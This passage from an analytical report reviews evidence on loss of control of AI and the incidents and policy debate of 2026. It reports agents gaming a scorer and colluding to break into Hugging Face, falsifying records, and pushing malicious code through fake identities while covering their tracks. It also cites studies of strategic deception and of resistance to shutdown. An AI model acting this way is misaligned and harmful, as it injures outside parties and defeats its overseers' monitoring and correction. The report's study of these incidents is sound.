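That last observation is weaker than it looks, because undetected misbehaviour would not appear in the evidence. This concern is worth taking seriously because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a model penalised for evading oversight sometimes learns to get past the monitor instead of doing what its developers intended.

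### Grading the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 experiments behind such findings. They used earlier writing on how AI might escape control to identify eight properties that would help a system do so. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 study-property pairs to rate.

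Three of the authors rated each pair independently on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that seems to know it is taking a test may only have memorised the questions.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole property. An experiment on online debates covers only part of persuasion.
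- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The team gave each study several scores, each of which was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Mostly "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The team then combined the studies on each property, and rated the property speculative if the evidence for and against it was about equal.

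Since raters can disagree about borderline cases, the team also worked out what a stricter and a more generous rater might have concluded.

| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
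| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards it) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
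| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". Strategic deception has the strongest support, since even a strict rater would keep that rating for it. But most of the deception experiments prompted or strongly steered the model, so they do not show that a model would deceive people without encouragement. The self-preservation experiments have a similar weakness. In one, which tested 16 models, a model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was set.

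Autonomous replication is speculative in the sense that the evidence conflicts. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported signs that models could copy themselves, while Black and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles to copy itself without human help.

Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness seems to contradict Bengio and colleagues, who found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Much of the difference arises because the two teams asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that models know about themselves, and gave less weight to studies in which a model might have recognised a published test from its training data. That distinction matters less to anyone who relies on safety tests, because a model that recognises a test from memory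 can still behave differently during it.

### What "weakly plausible" means

In this framework, plausibility grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that a claim is true. A claim with a 90% chance of being true would still rate as weakly plausible if all the experiments behind it were artificial, so lawmakers cannot use the rating as the probability in a cost-benefit calculation. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight properties into a single rating, because nobody knows which combination would be enough for an escape.

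The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. By October 2026, when the assessment appeared, the length of task that agents can complete had more than quadrupled, even on the slowest of METR's trends. The assessment also leaves out passive loss of control.

The review probably overrepresents alarming studies, because the team favoured influential papers and striking results attract more attention than null results. All three raters are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Despite these leanings, the review found only weak evidence, which makes its conclusion more credible as a description of the research up to 2025.

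Uuk and colleagues ask policymakers to treat the verdict as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". Later measurements can be compared with it, but it cannot set an upper limit on the risk, because the theoretical argument for loss of control concerns more capable systems. According to that argument, an agent with almost any goal gains by staying switched on and acquiring resources. A weak agent's failure to do so does not refute the argument.

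This is correct but incomplete, because a theory that weak findings can never count against would be impossible to test. Repeated measurements could test it. If models became much more capable while deception and self-preservation stayed rare, that would be evidence against the theory. A little evidence of this kind already exists. In a set of cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more. The institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

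None of the 25 pairs scored "reasonable" on external validity. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps none ever will, because a realistic test would give the model a real chance to escape. If an evidence-first policy required such a test, lawmakers could be left waiting for evidence that is too dangerous to gather.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not require the same standard of evidence for every risk, since loss of control will tend to look less proven than dangers with simpler causes. That is reasonable for rules that require tests and reports. It is risky for expensive restrictions, which would then require the least evidence for the dangers that are hardest to test.

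### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked real targets, though no one had planned it. Early that month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

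The apparent motive was to pass the test. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to get round.

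METR found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and justified it as useful to the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. At least one refused and called another agent's conduct "malicious", according to an excerpt reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

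The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Early the next day, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR does not know why, so it cannot say whether anyone at OpenAI stopped the attack on purpose. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

The harm is harder to determine because the terms of the investigation excluded the extent of the security breach. Besides affecting Hugging Face, agents ran code in a computing environment that someone else was renting from the cloud company Modal. OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

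METR's account is the best independent one, but it has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact what they published. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested legally requiring companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

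### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Two weeks later, agents run by a government body, AISI, also attacked outsiders. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and run it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

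In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

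The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Here too the agents were trying to complete their task. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

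In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out whether the model had thought it was a game. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

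The people in the recreated tests were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even where its reasons were bad, and the tests are weaker evidence of how it treats real people. But it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. A model that readily concludes it is in a simulation is dangerous even if it means no harm, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour on that ground. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

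Newer models behaved better in the follow-up experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had detected that they were being tested. If they had detected the tests, the improvement might disappear in real use.

### An incident that nobody noticed for months

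Anthropic has disclosed four other cases in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations. In each, an evaluation partner's test was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

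The wide search is good evidence that such intrusions were rare at Anthropic, at least in the kinds of work the search covered. But the January case shows that "no known incidents" can mean an incident has happened and not yet been found. When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February, a Claude model had already broken into a real organisation's systems, and its developer did not find out for seven months. One intrusion of this kind would not have overturned their judgment, but they could not take it into account.

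### Why "not shown in tests" does not mean "not able"

Part of the gap is a matter of numbers. If an agent misbehaves in a share q of its runs, the chance that n independent runs show no misbehaviour is

(1 − q)^n.

In AISI's test, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, or about nine runs each if the runs were split evenly. A model that attacked outsiders in a quarter of its runs would still have about a one in 13 chance of attacking no one in nine runs. Behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would most likely not appear in a test of 122 runs, but it would appear about 20 times among 20,000 agents each doing one run.

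Rare behaviour matters more when agents can influence one another. In the OpenAI incident, a single agent set up the main message board, and about 1,200 ended up using it. Testers running a few dozen agents in isolation might never have seen one start such a board, and could not have seen what hundreds of agents did with it. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn from the results.

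The test itself can also affect the result. A model may do better with different tools or prompts, or may perform below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues also point out that most experiments study one property at a time, whereas an escape would depend on how the properties work together.

Tests can also overstate the danger. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), cited by Uuk and colleagues, compare research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s and warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has simpler explanations. A model that lies when a researcher tells it to win at all costs may never lie to customers in ordinary use.

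A regulator who hears that a model "cannot" copy itself needs to know which version the testers used, when they tested it, how many runs they did, what tools the agents had, and whether the agents could cooperate. Without those details, the claim means only that nobody has yet seen the model copy itself.

### Loss of control or bad supervision

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the July incidents as part of a series that points to "a control problem". On this reading, agents took actions that their developers had not authorised and that affected people outside the tests, and the organisations in charge found out too late to prevent them. One of METR's investigators shares this view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

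Others blame the people running the tests. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off (Willison (2026)), which treats AISI, not the model, as the attacker. AISI concedes much of this. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks that models had stopped answering test questions and begun doing something else, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. In AISI's test, the off switch worked, and the agents did not try to break out of the isolated environment they ran in.

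Bad supervision explains the AISI incident fairly well, since the institute itself had allowed the access and could cut it off within an hour. It explains the OpenAI incident less well, because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart and the barrier failed.

Better monitoring would help in both cases, but it relies on accurate records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, never about fooling people. METR could not rule out having missed larger falsifications.

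Poor supervision explains why nobody stopped an agent from attacking a company, but not why the agent attacked after describing the attack as unethical in its own reasoning. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the supervisors provided the opportunity, while the capability and propensity came from the models.

The control reading also has a weakness, because the agents appear to have been seeking a good test result rather than freedom or a way to avoid shutdown. This partly fits the theory, which expects dangerous behaviour to arise as a means to an unrelated end, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. But it leaves the theory's central prediction untested. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task might also resist a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, or it might stop when told to. METR's investigation did not cover whether the OpenAI agents would have done anything worse in other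 circumstances.

Both readings fit the known facts and differ mainly in what they predict. AISI is introducing tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". If supervision was the whole problem, such measures should end these incidents even as models improve. If the models' propensities also matter, similar incidents should keep occurring wherever the controls fall behind.

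Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology depends on these controls. The incidents suggest that the controls would have helped a great deal. They also show that a leading AI company and a government AI security institute did not have enough controls, though few organizations had better reason to have them.

### Which degree of loss of control

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, all of the incidents are deviations.

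| Incident | Known harm | How it ended | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Break-ins at outside companies; METR did not assess the full extent | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; Hugging Face cut off access two days after the break-in | Deviation, on present evidence |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | None found | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the activity began | Deviation |
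| Anthropic's four cases | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Anthropic found them afterwards by searching transcripts | Deviation |

Nothing published suggests damage near the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins. But "deviation" also covers the agent that bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest price, and 700 agents cooperating in an attack on a company are plainly more worrying. The scale measures damage, not the abilities an incident reveals or how close it came to being worse. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code from Mythos 5, the harm might have been much greater, even though the model would have been no more capable.

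Laws based on damage can also miss incidents in which nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a loss of control, because it injured no one. The law's deception clause might have applied, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it does not cover fooling an automatic scorer. AISI has no reporting duty under the law because it is not a developer.

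The claim that AI cannot yet escape control is therefore false if it refers to deviation. Agents have acted outside their developers' control for days, against real targets, combining long autonomous work with deception. Bengio and colleagues had judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the combination of abilities an escape would need. The July agents did not have all of these abilities, but they had more of them than one would expect from the February finding.

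For bounded loss of control, the claim accurately describes what has happened, but it has become less certain as a description of what models can do. AISI's incident stayed harmless partly because a volunteer was careful, and OpenAI's agents were looking for a test score when they could have been looking for something more valuable.

Strict loss of control would require an AI system to keep itself running and gather resources while people try to stop it. No known system has shown that it can do this, and the incidents did not test it. When people tried to remove the agents from Hugging Face and stop AISI's runs, they succeeded, but it took people three days to notice at AISI and seven months in Anthropic's January case.

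## June to December 2026: positions that changed and positions that held

Between June and November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published three essays on AI policy, each time calling for stricter measures than before. He explained his reasoning in each, so readers can see which of his premises had changed. His opponents in the US government mostly kept their conclusions, although the White House did more in the autumn than its statements had suggested it would.

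### June: from disclosure to mandatory testing

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier choice to ask for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought it clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. But it did not know what form these dangers would take, or how to test for them and reduce them. A detailed law written then would probably have created pointless duties and missed the worst risks. Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy had this problem. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up most of the compliance work, while serious risks were left out. Such a policy is also far easier to revise than a statute.

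This argument is about e, the share of the loss that an early rule would prevent. Unlike Ng and LeCun, Amodei never thought the danger was remote. He agreed with the anticipatory camp about where AI was heading, but he agreed with the evidence-first camp about what to do in the meantime because a rule aimed at the wrong target would prevent none of that loss.

By June he thought the facts had changed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed, in his view, that AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He wrote that "it is time to go beyond transparency" and proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

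Under this proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Safeguards would keep officials from favouring particular companies.

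The new evidence supported some of the four tests more than others. Mythos Preview showed a danger from hacking. Amodei wrote only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind", yet he still wanted tests for loss of control. This applies the anticipatory approach to a fairly light measure. He was more cautious about burdensome ones. He wrote that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need harsher rules, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He said governments should design policies for "the dangers that are emerging today" and prepare to add to them quickly.

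### September: slower development

Amodei's caution about going further lasted three months. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

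The acceleration changed his forecast, and METR's study of Anthropic a month later gave the new forecast some support. In June he had treated agents that act against people's wishes as a future danger. The break-in changed that view, because hundreds of agents had attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assigned work.

The testing regime he had proposed in June would probably not have prevented the break-in. An aviation regulator inspects an aircraft before it carries passengers, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, and some of them ran on a model the company had not released. Blocking a model's release cannot prevent harm it does before then, which is a good reason to regulate how companies develop models as well as when they may sell them.

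Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that was more capable but no more misaligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would count as bounded loss of control on the scale of Stix and colleagues. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

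In this argument, propensity stays fixed while capability grows. This is a sensible way to forecast, since METR has documented how the July agents behaved and AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more. The forecast may still be too pessimistic, because developers will try to train the behaviour out.

Nobody has shown how much more capability the botnet would require. If the METR trends described earlier continue, agents would be able to complete tasks roughly 2 to 4 times as long after six months and 3 to 17 times as long after a year. But task length is weak evidence of whether agents could keep control of computers that people were trying to take back. Hugging Face shut the July agents out two days after they got in. A persistent botnet would have to survive that kind of response, and no known AI system has done so.

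Amodei at least gave a date, so people can check his worry by September 2027. If no AI system can do such a thing by then, that will count against him, though only weakly if companies have slowed down or improved their defences.

If he is right about the date, ordinary legislation is too slow. California needed 23 months to get from its first bill to a law in force, about twice his longer estimate. That may be why his three-step plan began with something a company could do alone:

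1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can raise legal problems.
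3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been useless

Amodei denied that he had simply adopted the position of the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that the proposal "made little sense" at the time because nobody could have put the extra months to use. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He considered current models extremely valuable to study, and thought an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

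He is largely right about experiments on the most worrying behaviour. A six-month pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 and weaker models. No group of 2023 agents could have organised an attack through a message board, so researchers could not have studied why a group would do this.

Even so, there was something to learn. Bing Chat had threatened users in February 2023, weeks before the letter appeared, and with Microsoft's cooperation researchers could have used the time to study why. The coin-collecting agent was far simpler than GPT-4, yet it had already shown them one way that training can go wrong. (Biologists, for that matter, learned a great deal about genes from bacteria.)

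The claim also covers only one use of time. The letter had called for shared safety protocols, outside audits and rules on liability, and people can work on all of these before any model can deceive them. This work is also slow. In July 2026 AISI still had no system designed to monitor its tests as they ran. Amodei himself complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, and in September that society needs more time to deliberate. If policy is that slow, an extra six months has some value whenever it comes.

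It is harder to say whether anyone would have used a 2023 pause to build institutions. Amodei recalls that most policymakers then saw AI as a mundane technology, and a pause that produced nothing might have made people less willing to accept another one later. But Britain set up its AI Safety Institute within months of the letter. A pause would probably have helped alignment research little and governments modestly, which is a milder criticism than "little sense".

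Somebody could also repeat his reasoning in 2028 and say that the models of 2026 had been too weak to teach anyone much, because models become more informative as they become more dangerous. The argument favours slowing down now only if little time remains, and that premise comes from the 6-to-12-month forecast.

### November: a speed limit measured in days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His remedy had changed more than his premises. He still thought AI was moving too fast and still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed developers could make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever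 came to believe otherwise.

His view of how much to leave to companies changed. In September he had wanted governments to require embedded evaluators and to help companies coordinate. Now he wanted a statute that would also limit how quickly a company could use a new model to help develop its successor. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The speed limit is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and adds that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

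Based on METR's trends, the table shows roughly how much the length of tasks agents can complete would grow during each of these waits.

| Waiting period | If the length doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 60 days | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| 90 days | 34% | 67% | 102% |

A wait would hold back less than this, because the company's staff would continue the research with older models. A 14-day wait would therefore delay progress very little on any of the trends. A 90-day wait might set a company back by much of a doubling at the fastest rate, but it would give testers time to study a model before the company used it to develop the next one.

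Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but he now thinks the figure is closer to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, might run through six more generations of Claude, and 14 days for each would come to 12 weeks.

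One good point in the fog comparison is that when nobody knows where the edge is, driving a little more slowly mainly postpones the fall, unless the driver can use the time to see better. Amodei believes research on current models will let people see better, so the two disagree about how quickly alignment research can produce results, which nobody has measured.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 has an innocent explanation, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would make them all wait. But a company that mainly wanted good publicity might behave the same way. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to cost the company much.

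### Arguments about motive

The September essay had started a much louder argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to it, and Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). President Donald Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (AP, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

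RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects, and said the United States must not lose an AI race with China. The comparison will persuade only people who already share his view of climate science. The point about China is serious, but it concerns the disadvantage of slowing down and would be just as true if AI were about to escape control.

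Vice President JD Vance was milder, telling reporters that every technology carries risks and that the administration wanted to regulate AI intelligently. But Sunil reports that Vance found it "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Trump and Vance were both puzzled that AI companies were asking for regulation, but their explanations conflict. One implies that regulation would ruin the companies, which would leave them no selfish reason to ask for it, while the other treats it as a Trojan horse from which they expect to gain. Both could be true only if the rules hurt some companies and helped others, for instance by keeping out small rivals. It is worth checking the text of any bill for such effects, which doesn't require deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

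David Sacks, who had been the White House adviser on AI until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, went further by blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he made this charge and suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. After Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

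In August 2025 Sacks argued from evidence about AI itself, but his remarks quoted in newspapers in September 2026 were mostly about who was speaking and why. He kept the same conclusion but gave a different argument for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not somebody orchestrated Coxon's resignation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation, so the basic facts don't depend on the honesty of Amodei or anyone else who wants regulation.

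Motive matters more when the public has to take somebody's word. METR's reports are the main evidence about how the July agents reasoned and how fast research at Anthropic is accelerating, and much of the underlying material is secret. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Sacks also questioned METR's independence. That objection deserves an answer, and giving other investigators wider access would address it better than any assurance.

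### Self-interest without a hoax

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case against Amodei. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Each of Amodei's proposals would also suit Anthropic, which already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone.

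Karpf's best point concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can punish a bank that obstructs them. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that, worked at the company and had the same skills as its staff would eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal.

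He overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, and in September for a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators. Self-regulation does accurately describe what existed in September, though, because Anthropic had made a promise that it could withdraw.

Karpf and Vance are both suspicious of AI companies' self-interest but draw very different conclusions from it. Vance takes it as a reason to be wary of the regulation the companies ask for, while Karpf takes it as a reason for the government to write tougher rules without them. Karpf cites Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies liable for harm far more aggressively. The companies' self-interest alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it is an argument for outside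 control if AI is dangerous and for leaving the market open if AI is harmless.

The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence of how worried they are. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. A company has no obvious reason to frighten investors with a hoax, but lawyers list even remote risks in such documents. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

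### Dangerous machines or dangerous people

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but think the danger lies with whoever builds or uses it. Sunil recalls that in 2025 Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and singled out American models for their hacking ability. Karpf holds companies responsible, as Gebru and colleagues did in 2023.

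The comparison with a sword covers misuse, but it fits the July incident badly because nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Karpf's view fits better, since a company chose to run those agents and failed to contain them. Karpf's view is also compatible with nearly everything Amodei proposed, because every rule in Amodei's outline would apply to a company.

Altman feared both losing control to AI and one person or company using a very powerful system to impose its worldview on everyone else. He wrote that avoiding both requires "walking a narrow middle path". Remedies for the two dangers can conflict. An agreement among a few leading companies to slow down might reduce the risk of losing control, but it would also let those companies decide together how fast everyone else may go.

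This is roughly what Sacks objected to. Constantin reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI they could agree between themselves not to make superintelligence if they did not want it. He said they should stop claiming that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability. In his view, liability and the market already disciplined them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that the mood was "becoming a panic".

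His reliance on liability has the same limits as Anthropic's argument against SB 1047 in 2024, though they matter less for a richer company. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and a company worth that much could pay for $300 billion of damage done by a botnet. But a court would first have to establish which company's agents were responsible. Amodei answered in November that regulation should be added to liability and should not protect companies from it.

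European law is moving the same way. Constantin writes that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a producer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The EU also has its AI Act, so it evidently saw no need to choose between the two approaches.

Very few of the officials' remarks addressed what AI systems can do. Trump told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", but newspapers reported no evidence for this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better argument against Amodei's forecast, since they at least explain why capable systems might stay within limits.

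### The White House accord

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The accord's text is less ambitious than its name suggests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

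The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reports that Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" could allow stricter rules later. Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

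Basu treats the accord as Washington's response to the summer's series of safety failures. Trump instead presented it as proof that the industry could govern itself, and conceded nothing about future capability. He had changed what the government asked of companies but not what he said about the danger. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that it did not consider every fear of AI a hoax. Amodei welcomed the hotline in November.

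Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no standard to audit against for the first month.

The appeal of voluntary measures is that they can start sooner than legal ones. If the companies keep to the accord's timetable, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas the audit duty in Illinois starts only in 2028. But the accord sets no fine for a company that misses the date or ignores its auditor. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had people who saw the problem,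 but they lacked the power to make anyone act. Forming another safety team will not fix this unless the January standards give safety staff that power.

### Congress

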